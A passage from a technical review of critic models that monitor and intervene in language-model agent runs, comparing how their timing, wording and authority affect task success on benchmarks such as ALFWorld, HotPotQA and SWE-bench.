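Even with the best variant for each explorer, the critic's effect on success ranged from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 2.8. The critic raised success only on ALFWorld, where every explorer working alone failed at least 83% of the time. This fits the prediction from human pairs that weak explorers gain most. But a high failure rate did not guarantee a gain. Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of GAIA tasks alone and still did worse with all four variants. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so its results can reliably show only differences of about 12 points or more, and MiniMax's losses are the only clear ones there.

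The 2.8-point gain is about six more ALFWorld tasks out of 202. The reported p-value is 0.014, but if that is uncorrected, adjusting for four variants raises it to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as an indication of direction, not a precise estimate.

The pilot correctly predicted that Qwen-3-8B would gain on ALFWorld, but it overestimated the gain. The explorer failed 94% of the time in the full run. At that failure rate, the pilot's *r* and *d* imply a gain of about eight points, but the actual gains were between one and three. The pilot's 56% disruption rate was also a rough estimate. If each of the 50 tasks ran three times, the explorer succeeded alone about 16 times, and the critic disrupted nine of those successes.

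### How an interruption spoils a correct answer

On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues found disruptions only on questions that the explorer had answered correctly alone within its first step or two. One question asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Alone, Qwen-3-8B correctly answered Laurie Metcalf, but when the critic interrupted, the explorer began to search. The search triggered another interruption, and the explorer used up its steps without giving an answer. In another run, the explorer had the right Cantonese slang term for Westerners, "gweilo". After three interruptions, it gave the term in Chinese characters, which did not match the expected answer.

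Vasudev and colleagues conclude that critics should not intervene in the first two steps, but they do not report what share of all successes ended that early. If nearly all successes did, nearly all disruptions would also occur in those steps, whatever the critic's timing. On ALFWorld, the one benchmark where the critic had helped, allowing only late interventions removed the gain. Qwen-3-8B's success rates were 4.3% and 5.8%, compared with 5.8% without a critic.

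MiniMax's results worsened most because it often gave no answer. On HotPotQA, the share of runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. The 15-action limit contributed to this, and a harness that reserved the last action for an answer might have prevented some of these failures.

With the raw probabilities, the critic interrupted MiniMax and GLM-4.7 about equally often on HotPotQA (2.8 and 2.5 times per task), yet MiniMax lost at least 26 points and GLM-4.7 at most three. The number of interruptions does not explain this gap, and the models seem to respond very differently to the same interruption.

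The results also do not fully show that an accurate critic caused the harm. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 questions when working alone, but the critic intervened three or more times on 78. The critic therefore gave repeated warnings on at least 36 questions that the explorer could answer by itself. AUROC measures only how well a critic ranks runs, so a critic can score 0.94 and still flag most good runs.

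### Would a better critic have helped?

Raising the critic's alarm threshold did not stop it from lowering the score. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, and the best one gave 54%, below the 57% without a critic. Interrupting at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its standard threshold, so the critic's choice of when to interrupt added a few points at most.

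Larger critics did not predict failure better either. Four versions with 14 billion parameters reached AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93, all below the small critic's, some only slightly. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the training data. However, none of the larger critics intervened in a run, and all were trained to output a number. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a strong general model that reads the run and explains what is wrong.

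The wording of the message had mixed effects. Removing the text from the appended warning raised Qwen's HotPotQA score from 49.7% to 52.0%. But an appended warning without text should give the explorer nothing new to read, so its score should have returned to about 57%. Either the harness changed something else in the run, or a five-point difference is within the normal variation between runs.

After the critic flagged an action, the explorer's own model wrote an explanation. Longer explanations raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The critic had supplied only a probability, so the explanations could not include a fault the critic had found.

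Other experiments suggest that a specific message is safer than a general warning. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a generic intervention on unfamiliar tasks lowered the F1 score for the details of an agent's tool calls from 35.3% to 31.7%. With a message that identified the doubtful detail, the score was 36.7%. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, discuss Outcome Monitors, a system that warns an agent and tells it which tools it can use to recover. The content of the message made a difference, but moving the same number of warnings to other points in the run had no detectable effect. A designer can also filter the messages, as *Opera* (2026) does with audits. Without the audits, its gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 drops from 7.9 to 2.6 points.

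Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the maximum gain from a perfect predictor. If the harness rolled back actions only in runs that would otherwise fail, there would be no disruptions and the gain would be *p* × *r*. On HotPotQA, this gain was 4.0 points for MiniMax, 4.7 for GLM and 7.7 for Qwen. Running the explorer twice and always choosing the better result would gain more, between 6.7 and 11.0 points.

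The limit of four to eight points applies only to this rollback. A critic that identified the fault could raise *r* and therefore the limit. The advantage of choosing between two finished runs depends on a perfect judge. When one run succeeded and the other failed, choosing by the critic's scores selected the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

### How many recoveries would have happened anyway?

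An explorer's results vary between runs, so some failures turn into successes on a second run without any help. Suppose an explorer solves each task half the time. If it runs every task again, half of its failures become successes and half of its successes become failures. A critic that did nothing would therefore appear to have a 50% recovery rate and a 50% disruption rate.

This variation is large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. One agent solved 34.4% of the issues in an average attempt. Over five attempts it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% every time. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then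 one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the issue. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail in two such runs with no intervention.

Vasudev and colleagues matched their runs by task and random seed, but they did not report recoveries and disruptions between two runs without a critic. Their ceiling estimates allow a rough comparison. The gain from choosing the better of two runs equals the share of tasks that the first run failed and the second solved. The gain from a perfect predictor equals the share of tasks that the critic recovered, and subtracting the change in success rate from that share gives the share it disrupted. The table shows these calculations for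 calibrated rollback on HotPotQA, assuming that both runs in the best-of-two comparison had no critic.

| Explorer | Recovery rate: critic / plain rerun | Disruption rate: critic / plain rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% / 26% | 18% / 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% / 23% | 9% / 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11% / 31% | 46% / 17% |

For Qwen and GLM, the critic disrupted no more successes than a plain rerun would have, but it did harm because failing runs recovered less often with it than with a fresh attempt. For MiniMax, the critic did harm by disrupting successes far more often than a rerun would have. These are estimates from rounded averages. The paper also counts recoveries and disruptions directly for HotPotQA and GAIA combined, but its figures for GLM, 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, would mean a large gain, which does not fit the success rates.

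*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of robot agents that write code, also found that generating a new program recovered more failures (70.6%) than having the model first reflect on its mistake (56.0%).

Variation between runs distorts the threshold, although it does not bias the overall change in success. If a critic does nothing, chance recoveries and chance disruptions cancel out on average, so *p* × *r* equals (1 − *p*) × *d*. The critic will then appear to have a threshold, *d*/(*r* + *d*), equal to *p*, the explorer's own failure rate.

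The ALFWorld pilot's disruption rate of 56% could be mostly luck. If an explorer fails 89% of its tasks and a rerun turns 7% of the failures into successes, the same rerun will turn about 57% of the successes into failures. An explorer that fails only 40% of its tasks should lose at most 40% of its successes on a rerun, and usually far fewer, so the calculated loss of 29 points is a poor forecast for a stronger explorer.

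Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic. A pilot that size can detect a large drop like MiniMax's, but not a small gain. If two runs without a critic have different outcomes on 22% of tasks, as the estimates for Qwen imply, their success rates on 50 tasks will typically differ by about seven percentage points by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a gain of two points on their 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each agent.

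A pilot should also run the explorer at least twice without the critic, to measure how often results change anyway. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, makes this kind of comparison with a placebo. On one task, having the robot retreat spoiled successful attempts at a rate 12.6 percentage points above the placebo rate (confidence interval 0.8 to 24.2).

A more precise method is to copy a run just before the intervention, then continue one copy with it and one without. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this on ALFWorld in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, after giving the explorer an outdated observation or withholding one. One copy asked the environment for the current observation, and the other continued without it. Both had the same history and decoding settings, so any difference in outcome came from the intervention. A gate trained on this data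 to decide when to refresh the observation raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, or nine more successes in 300 runs. However, the errors were artificial, and the refresh supplied a fact, whereas a critic usually supplies an opinion.

*RIPPLE* (2026) applies the same method to critiques in coding tasks. It kept the run so far, the remaining budget and the random seed the same and changed only the critique. Compared with no critique, a full critique, with a diagnosis and a direction for the repair, raised recovery by 23.1 points and reduced newly failing tests by 4.4 points. The result covers only selected points in the runs, and the model critiqued its own work, but it shows that a specific critique can cause recoveries.

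### Hard tasks and bad runs

A critic that predicts failure may have learned which tasks are hard without learning to recognise when a run goes wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software issues that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first issue nine times and the second once. A predictor could assign a failure probability of 0.1 to every attempt at the first issue and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. It would reach an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs without using any information about individual runs, but it could not distinguish failures from successes within either issue.

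The same thing happens in large collections of runs. A score based only on how often each task fails reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.500 among runs of the same task by the same model. Predictors that read the early part of a run scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 among such runs. Over 99.9% of the pairs compared in an overall AUROC are runs of different tasks or models, so a high value is almost no evidence that a predictor can tell which individual runs will fail.

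Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found much the same for seven recent models that each attempted the SWE-bench Verified issues once. A score based on how many other models failed an issue reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors based on the run itself. Adding a run-based predictor to what was already known about the issue and the model did not measurably improve the predictions.

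In repeated runs of two older models, 53% of the variation in outcomes came from the difficulty of the issue and 42% from differences between runs of the same model. Many failures were therefore bad runs that another attempt could fix. An alarm that mainly detects hard issues will miss many of these and flag the failures that another attempt is least likely to fix.

The 0.94 AUROC of Vasudev and colleagues' critic is also an overall figure, from a test set of only 21 tasks. Nobody has reported how well the critic separates good and bad runs of the same task. If it mostly recognises hard tasks, it will also interrupt the occasional run on them that would have succeeded, and it will have nothing useful to tell the explorer.

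A correct prediction of failure does not show that intervening will help. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) compares the outcomes of different actions from the same point in a run. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, intervening was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting 48%. Adjusting the predicted probabilities to match actual failure rates did not improve the decisions.

In one collection of runs by Llama models, bad runs became easier to recognise as they went on. The AUROC among runs of the same task rose from 0.52 after two turns, which is close to chance, to 0.65 after twenty. In a second collection, from the stronger model Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50 throughout. Across 17 models in a third collection, failures were generally harder to predict the more capable the model was. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that abandoning runs early saves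 enough tokens to solve more tasks only if this AUROC reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. A critic that only comments might be useful at a lower AUROC, because a wrong comment may do less damage than abandoning a good run.

Critics trained by reinforcement learning have a similar weakness. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) took partly finished runs on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, and sampled several next actions for each. They continued the run several times from every action and compared the average results with the ranking from a standard critic, which estimates future reward. The ranking was most accurate near the end of a task, and its accuracy approached chance far from the end. Adding a separate prediction of whether the task would succeed improved the critic, and agents trained with the improved critic beat most of the other methods.

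A critic that outputs only a number is therefore least reliable early in a long task, when a correction could save the most work. Evidence of a specific fault can be reliable even at that stage. In the online shop example, the crashed test's output showed after only two tests that change 36 remained untested, so the critic did not need to predict whether the whole run would fail.

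## Choosing the moment to intervene

A critic that can recognise a crashed test is of little use if the harness calls it too late. The harness can call it at fixed intervals, when a rule detects a suspicious pattern, when a score suggests that help would be worthwhile, or when the explorer asks. It can also combine these methods, as *Opera* does. Frequent calls catch errors sooner, but they cost more and give the critic more chances to disrupt a good run.

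### At fixed intervals

SWE-PRM, a 2025 system by Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues, has a critic regularly compare a coding agent's recent steps with a list of typical errors. These checks can come at a bad moment. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a similar critic commented every five steps. At step 10 the explorer opened the code that contained the bug, but the critic wrongly concluded that the explorer had not found the bug and told it to keep exploring. Five steps later the critic suggested a fix, but the explorer had already decided to end the run.

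Each check also makes the explorer wait. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that avoids this. Every few steps, the harness sends the run so far to a model that looks for ignored instructions, loops and repeated tool errors. The explorer keeps working during the review. After each action, the harness checks whether the review is ready and adds any advice to the explorer's next prompt. The advice can therefore arrive several steps after the mistake. In the online shop example, this delay would mean a few pointless tests, but the advice would come too late if the explorer had already submitted its answer.

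In 91% of the 5,194 conversations with a single intervention, a language model judged that the explorer recovered, meaning that it stopped the misbehaviour and made clear progress in the next 15 steps. This rate does not measure task success. Counting only conversations with a single intervention also favours recovery, because continued misbehaviour could trigger a second message and move the conversation into another group, where the rate was about 80%. Some loops would also have ended without help.

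A 15-day trial on live traffic is better evidence. Nanda and colleagues turned Wink on for half of it and found statistically significant reductions in tool failures, tokens per session and interventions by engineers. These results show that sessions ran more smoothly, but they don't measure whether the finished code was correct.

The best interval may depend on how the run is going. In *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 advised GPT-5-mini, the explorer, every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps on 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Of the 155 issues that the explorer had failed alone, it solved 24% with a check every three steps and 14% with one every 15. Of the 145 it had solved alone, it still solved at least 88% at every interval. Frequent checks mainly helped with the first group, but they increased token use by about 50% in the second. However, an issue's group isn't known in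 advance, and some results in both groups would have changed on a plain rerun.

### When a rule detects a problem

Rules can watch every step without calling a model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, had the harness sort a coding agent's actions into three phases: locating the bug, patching it and validating the patch. The harness intervened when the agent

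- skipped a phase, for example by submitting an unvalidated patch
- repeated a cycle of actions without progress
- stayed in one phase too long, for example by navigating for five steps without an edit.

In the first two cases, the harness deleted the latest step and sent a diagnosis. In the third, it kept the step and added a suggestion. The monitoring added less than ten milliseconds.

With the monitor, resolve rates rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points across three explorers, but only on issues selected because the agent kept going wrong on them. Liu and colleagues started with 153 cases that showed one of these problems, ran each three more times without the monitor, and kept the 86 in which the problem appeared at least twice. This is a reasonable way to test whether a message can break a loop, but it provides little evidence about typical runs. The agent had solved only nine of the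 86 without the monitor, so there were few successful runs for the monitor to disrupt.

With the monitor, the explorers solved ten more issues: four of 17 for DeepSeek-R1, three of 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and three of 46 for Devstral. Across all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, each explorer gained less than one percentage point. The comparison also favoured the monitor. Without it, an issue counted as solved only if every repeated run solved it, whereas the monitored agent apparently had one run per issue. An agent that solves an issue half the time solves it twice in a row only a quarter of the time, so a monitor that did nothing would appear to double its success rate.

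LivePlan, the system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, extends these rules and adds a critic.

1. The explorer proposes a step, and the harness checks the rules before running it.
2. If the step breaks no rule, it runs without comment.
3. If it does break one, the harness asks the critic for advice on the next step. If the critic has already advised within the last five steps, the harness sends a standard message instead.
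4. If the explorer is skipping a phase or going in circles, the harness also blocks the step, up to five times in a row. For milder problems, it lets the step run and adds the advice.

Liu and colleagues use rules to detect problems and have the critic decide only what to do about them. They separate the two jobs because requiring a model to give advice encourages it to find something wrong.

They compared LivePlan with the same critic model commenting every five steps. The comparison used 264 Python issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. In the last two columns, the first number is for the five-step critic and the second is for LivePlan.

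| Explorer | Resolved alone | Critic every five steps | LivePlan | Interventions per run | Solved issues lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 3.3 / 2.3 | 16 / 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 7.4 / 3.0 | 11 / 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 7.4 / 1.5 | 17 / 7 |

The five-step critic recovered 99 failed issues and LivePlan recovered 92, but LivePlan came out ahead because it lost only 11 solved issues, compared with 44 for the five-step critic. Liu and colleagues mainly blame misleading advice for the five-step critic's weaker results, but ordinary variation between runs could explain its losses. They also ran each explorer alone a second time and, judging by the success rates, about 44 issues solved the first time failed the second. The five-step critic may therefore have broken no more than a rerun would, while LivePlan also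 prevented some failures that would have happened by chance.

This comparison does not isolate timing, because LivePlan can also block steps and gives the critic the type of problem the rules found. LivePlan called the critic at least once in 83% to 94% of runs, so it was selective mostly about which steps within a run needed the critic.

Rules also miss errors that leave no unusual pattern of actions. When Wang and colleagues tested LivePlan on SWE-bench Lite, it left 152 of 300 issues unsolved and never intervened in 35 of them. In those runs, the explorer changed the wrong code, wrote faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem. The rules would probably also miss the crashed test in the shop example, because one failed command isn't a loop and the explorer moves on to the next test.

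### An interval that adapts

Cadence uses a model to detect problems and adjusts how often the harness calls it. At each check, the critic reads the steps since the last one and the explorer's next action. It then chooses between two kinds of intervention. An "advisory" lets the action run and adds advice for later steps. A "replacement" discards the action and has the explorer try again with the critic's guidance.

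The first check comes at step 5. After an advisory, the interval between checks grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. After a replacement, it returns to five steps. In a run with no serious problems, the checks fall at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45.

Wang and colleagues tested Cadence with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the explorer and GPT-5.2 as the critic. They used two harnesses: mini-swe-agent, which gives the explorer only a command line, and Moatless, which gives it 11 structured tools. The table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Lite and tokens per issue, including the critic's.

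| Critic | mini-swe-agent | Moatless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0%, 1.42 million | 24.0%, 0.32 million |
| Every three steps | 33.3%, 2.38 million | 33.0%, 0.48 million |
| Every five steps | 34.0%, 1.75 million | 30.7%, 0.39 million |
| Every seven steps | 26.3%, 1.33 million | 31.0%, 0.42 million |
| LivePlan | 26.7%, 1.47 million | 35.3%, 0.51 million |
| Cadence | 42.3%, 1.03 million | 39.7%, 0.48 million |

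Cadence did best in both harnesses, though its lead over LivePlan on Moatless was not statistically significant. LivePlan beat the five-step critic on Moatless but scored seven points lower than it on mini-swe-agent, possibly because free-form shell commands are harder to sort into phases. Designers should therefore retest a set of rules when they move it to a new harness.

The fixed-interval critics in this table could only add advice, so Cadence's lead may come from its ability to replace an action as well as from its schedule.

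### When the explorer seems unsure

A gate is a test that decides at each step whether to call the critic. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, derive one from the same comparison of benefit and cost as the rule for stopping a search. If *e* is the chance that the explorer's next action is wrong, *ρ* the chance that the critic corrects a wrong action, *γ* the average benefit of a correction and *c* the cost of calling the critic, the harness should call it when

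*ρ* × *γ* × *e* > *c*.

Their system, SAG, does not estimate these quantities. It uses the explorer's uncertainty as a stand-in for *e*, with a fixed threshold that replaces the other terms. The explorer gives each permitted action a probability, and the harness calculates

*S* = *H* + *M*.

*H* is the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to run from 0 (all the probability on one action) to 1 (all actions equally likely). *M* is 1 if the top action is less than about 1.22 times as likely as the second, and 0 otherwise. The harness calls the critic if *S* is above 0.4.

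Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Then *H* is 0.34, *M* is 0 and the explorer proceeds alone. If the probabilities are instead 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the top two are nearly tied, so *M* is 1 and the harness calls the critic whatever the value of *H*. The critic can then choose a different action, which the harness carries out.

Park and colleagues compared three policies: never calling the critic, calling it at every step, and calling it only when the gate opens. The figures below are success rates and tokens per task for Qwen2.5-7B, which served as both explorer and critic.

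| Benchmark | Never | Always | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.4%, 55,000 | 74.8%, 273,000 | 78.3%, 56,000 |
| BabyAI-Text (grid-world instructions) | 38.1%, 55,000 | 69.6%, 377,000 | 70.0%, 78,000 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 13.2%, 11,000 | 33.2%, 57,000 | 37.0%, 9,000 |

The gated critic used at most a fifth of the tokens that the constant critic used. It ran between two and three times per task, while the constant critic ran 7 to 15 times. Across three benchmarks and four model sizes, the gated critic had the higher success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the exception, the constant critic's success rate and token count are identical to those in another row of the results table, which may be a copying error.

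The size of gating's advantage over a constant critic is unclear. On ALFWorld, the constant critic scored 74.8% in one comparison and 62.0% in another with the same model, so gating's lead there could be 3.5 points or 16. SAG also fine-tunes the explorer on its successful runs during the test, but this does not explain most of the gain, since fine-tuning without a critic reached only 30.2% on ALFWorld, while gating without fine-tuning reached 72.3%.

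The gate fails when the explorer is confidently wrong. Park and colleagues compared 178 of the explorer's decisions in BabyAI-Text with those of a planning program. The explorer and the program disagreed on 46% of the decisions in the quarter with the highest *S*, but also on 18% in the quarter with the lowest. The gate also requires a list of permitted actions with a probability for each, and a coding agent that can type any command has no such list.

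### Learning where a message helps

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effect of intervening at every possible step. They took 1,864 runs by Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld. They went back to each step before the last, inserted a message and let the explorer finish. They did this separately with four kinds of message:

- a reflection on progress by the explorer's own model
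- feedback from a critic that checks the work in a copy of the environment, with a corrected next action if it finds a fault
- a next action chosen by a stronger model, which the explorer has to carry out
- guidance from an advisor that has notes on the explorer's typical failures, which the study calls memory-based guidance.

The roughly 82,000 resulting continuations show that the right moment to intervene is hard to find. The uncertainty measures that best identified failing runs differed from those that best identified the steps where a message would help. The best step also depended on the kind of message. When Li and colleagues ranked the steps of a run by how much each kind of message helped, the rankings for different kinds were only weakly correlated (0.02 to 0.19).

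Waiting for an error to appear was not the best strategy either. In AppWorld runs that a message could rescue, messages helped most in the middle of the run, while the first error, judged in hindsight, tended to fall in the last third. If that is typical, a good message often prevents an error instead of repairing one.

Their system, VoS (Value of Steering), learns from these results. It uses 14 measures of the explorer's uncertainty to predict how much a message at a given step would change the final score. It sends at most one message per run, and only if the predicted gain is above a threshold. The threshold limits the share of successful training runs that VoS would interrupt to between 5% and 30%, depending on the setting.

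VoS can intervene during a run or roll back a finished one. With memory-based guidance, it raised scores in all 12 combinations of benchmark, explorer and mode, by 7.8 points on average. Some of the gain came from giving the explorer a second chance, so Li and colleagues also restarted runs from the same steps without a message and subtracted the effect. For live interventions with Qwen, this left 15.7 of the 18.6 points gained on ALFWorld but eliminated the gain of about one point on AppWorld.

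The drawback is the training data, since the harness has to rerun the explorer from every step to produce it. A designer would have to repeat this for each new combination of explorer, task and kind of message.

### When the explorer asks

An explorer could also call the critic itself, as a tool. The harness then doesn't have to predict when help is needed, but the explorer must detect this itself. When Li and colleagues asked Gemma to state its confidence on AppWorld, it reported complete certainty at 86% of its steps. A monitor that used only this confidence achieved at most about a third of VoS's gain there.

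It worked better to ask the model whether its step was correct and record the probability it assigned to the answer "true", rather than the answer itself. This score was a poor predictor of which runs would fail, but of all the measures, it correlated most consistently with whether a message helped at a given step. The correlation was still weak, typically 0.15 for memory-based guidance. An explorer's output probabilities may therefore contain some information about when it needs help that is missing from its stated answers.

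These experiments suggest that an explorer would call the critic too rarely, but none of them tests this by letting the explorer decide when to call. In the shop example, the explorer mistook the crash for the checkout fault, so it would have had no reason to ask for help.

### Does it help to speak less often?

Wang and colleagues come closest to varying timing alone. In experiments with mini-swe-agent, they kept Cadence's critic and its two kinds of intervention and changed only the schedule.

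| Schedule | Resolved | Critic calls per issue | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three steps | 45.7% | 12.5 | 1.18 million |
| Every five steps | 42.0% | 8.0 | 1.20 million |
| Every seven steps | 33.3% | 5.1 | 1.03 million |
| Adaptive | 42.3% | 5.9 | 1.03 million |

The adaptive schedule matched the five-step schedule in issues solved, with 27% fewer critic calls and 15% fewer tokens. The three-step schedule solved ten more issues than the adaptive one, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24).

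The earlier five-step critic, which could only advise, resolved 34.0%. Giving the critic Cadence's power to replace an action raised this to 42.0%, and making the schedule adaptive added only 0.3 points. Nearly all of Cadence's lead over the earlier critic therefore seems to come from the power to replace actions, which fits the prediction from human pairs that authority matters more than advice.

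The clearest evidence for the adaptive schedule is its nine-point lead over the seven-step schedule at almost the same cost. That lead depends on the settings, since the resolve rate fell to 37.0% when the interval grew by four steps after each advisory instead of two, and to 34.0% when it grew by six. The default setting was also the best of the five that Wang and colleagues tried on these issues, so its score may be somewhat too high.

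Li and colleagues also compared VoS with five other methods of choosing the moment, keeping the message constant by using memory-based guidance with all six. For live interventions, VoS scored between 0.4 points below and 2.5 points above the best of the others. Its lead was larger when it could review a finished run before choosing where to roll back, reaching 15 points for Qwen on ALFWorld.

Staying silent helped most where a message was likely to do harm. Qwen solved 65.5% of AppWorld tasks alone. Sending the same guidance once in every run lowered that rate by 9.9 points, while VoS, which stayed silent in most successful runs, raised it by about one point. In terms of the recovery and disruption formula, VoS gave up some possible recoveries to avoid many disruptions.

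The message mattered at least as much as its timing. In live interventions with Gemma, using the critic's feedback instead of memory-based guidance cut VoS's gain from 4.6 points to 0.2 on AppWorld and from 8.1 to 2.7 on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues examined 284 failures with Cadence and attributed only 23 to timing, all of them short runs that ended before the first check. In 141 others, the critic misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor guidance, and in the remaining 120, the explorer did not fully carry out good advice.

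## What the critic says and how it follows up

Most of the Cadence failures that Wang and colleagues examined came from a wrong diagnosis or from good advice that the explorer did not fully carry out. Two other systems from 2026 take nearly opposite approaches to these problems. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, the critic gives general direction and leaves every command and code change to the explorer. In *Opera*, the critic must name the fault, the change to make and a way to check it, and it follows up until the fault is gone.

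### Advice without instructions

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues built the critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* for coding agents. Every 5 or 10 steps, it reads the task, as much of the run as fits in its context, and its own earlier comments, then checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step, misunderstanding the problem or continuing after the task is done. For each error it finds, it gives one sentence of evidence and one on how to recover. It ends with a verdict ("on track", "needs correction" or "critical intervention required") and one or two sentences of guidance. Its prompt forbids commands, code changes and hints about where in the code to look. After step 100 of 150, the prompt also includes an instruction to recommend submitting any useful work.

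The critic is a small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and the training has two stages.

1. **Imitation.** Claude Opus 4.6 comments on runs by two explorers on 500 training tasks, and the small model learns to reproduce the comments. Comments from failed runs stay in the data, because an explorer can fail despite good advice.
2. **Preference.** The small model writes ten comments at each review point, and Opus picks the best and worst by correctness and clarity. Training then makes the better comment more likely relative to the worse one.

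The second stage targets the vagueness that remained in the small model's comments after the first. In a sample of 132 review points, 29% of the small model's comments were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Opus's. Another 53% pointed in the right direction but were too vague. Only the 4B critic went through both stages because computing resources were limited.

The table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, in percent. The last column gives the share of runs in which the explorer submitted an answer, first alone and then with its best trained critic.

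| Explorer | No critic | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B | Trained 8B | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 75 / 69 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 | 93 / 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 58 / 100 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36 / 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 95 / 99 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 | 99 / 100 |

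The best of the trained critics raised all six explorers' resolve rates by 5.6 to 16.0 points, and every gain was statistically significant. Untrained critics helped much less. The untrained 4B critic gave only one explorer a gain of more than four points, and it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 3.6 points. The untrained 8B critic, tested with the two Qwen explorers, added about one point. Only 43% of the 8B critic's comments followed the required format, and 19% contained invented commands. Nearly all the errors it reported were about missing verification. In one run, it told the explorer to run a test script that did not exist, and the explorer later submitted a corrupted file.

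Part of the trained critics' gain may come from the reminder to submit, which only the critic's prompt contained. GLM-4.7-Flash rarely submitted when working alone, and even the untrained critic, presumably with the same reminder, raised GLM's resolve rate by eight points. A harness could send that reminder without a second model. But o3-mini gained 10.4 points even though it already submitted almost every time, and Qwen3-32B solved more issues while submitting less often.

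The explorers also started from a low level. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that uses the same harness, lists GPT-OSS-120B at 33.6% without a critic, close to the 34.8% it reached with one in this experiment. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues allowed 150 steps and 2,048 tokens per turn, whereas Vals AI gives each model its longest possible output. The critic may have partly made up for a tight limit.

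The advice carried over to other programming languages, but the effect was small. On 300 issues from Multi-SWE-Bench, none of them in Python, the 8B critic raised Qwen3-Next-80B from 9.7% to 11.7% and Qwen3-32B from 1.3% to 3.3%. That is six more issues for each explorer. (The paper's introduction gives gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points, which do not match its results table.)

With the 8B critic, explorer and critic together cost $0.03 to $0.04 per issue for the two Qwen explorers, compared with $0.17 to $0.27 with Opus as the critic. Qwen3-Next-80B alone cost $0.08 per issue. Adding the 8B critic cut that by more than half because the explorer needed fewer steps.

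The trained critic sometimes went beyond general advice. In one run, a missing package stopped the explorer from running any tests, much like the crash in the online shop example. The critic told it to work around the package or read the source code instead, and the explorer solved the issue. But the same comment named a file and line as the location of the bug, which the training was supposed to prevent. The comment may have helped by ending a loop or by giving away the location.

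### Backseat driving

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues call it backseat driving when the critic dictates concrete actions and the explorer only carries them out. They compared two prompts for Opus as the critic. One allowed only high-level advice, and the other, taken from SWE-PRM, also allowed commands and code. The table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Explorer | No critic | Opus, high-level | Opus, detailed |
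|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 26.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 38.2% | 48.0% |

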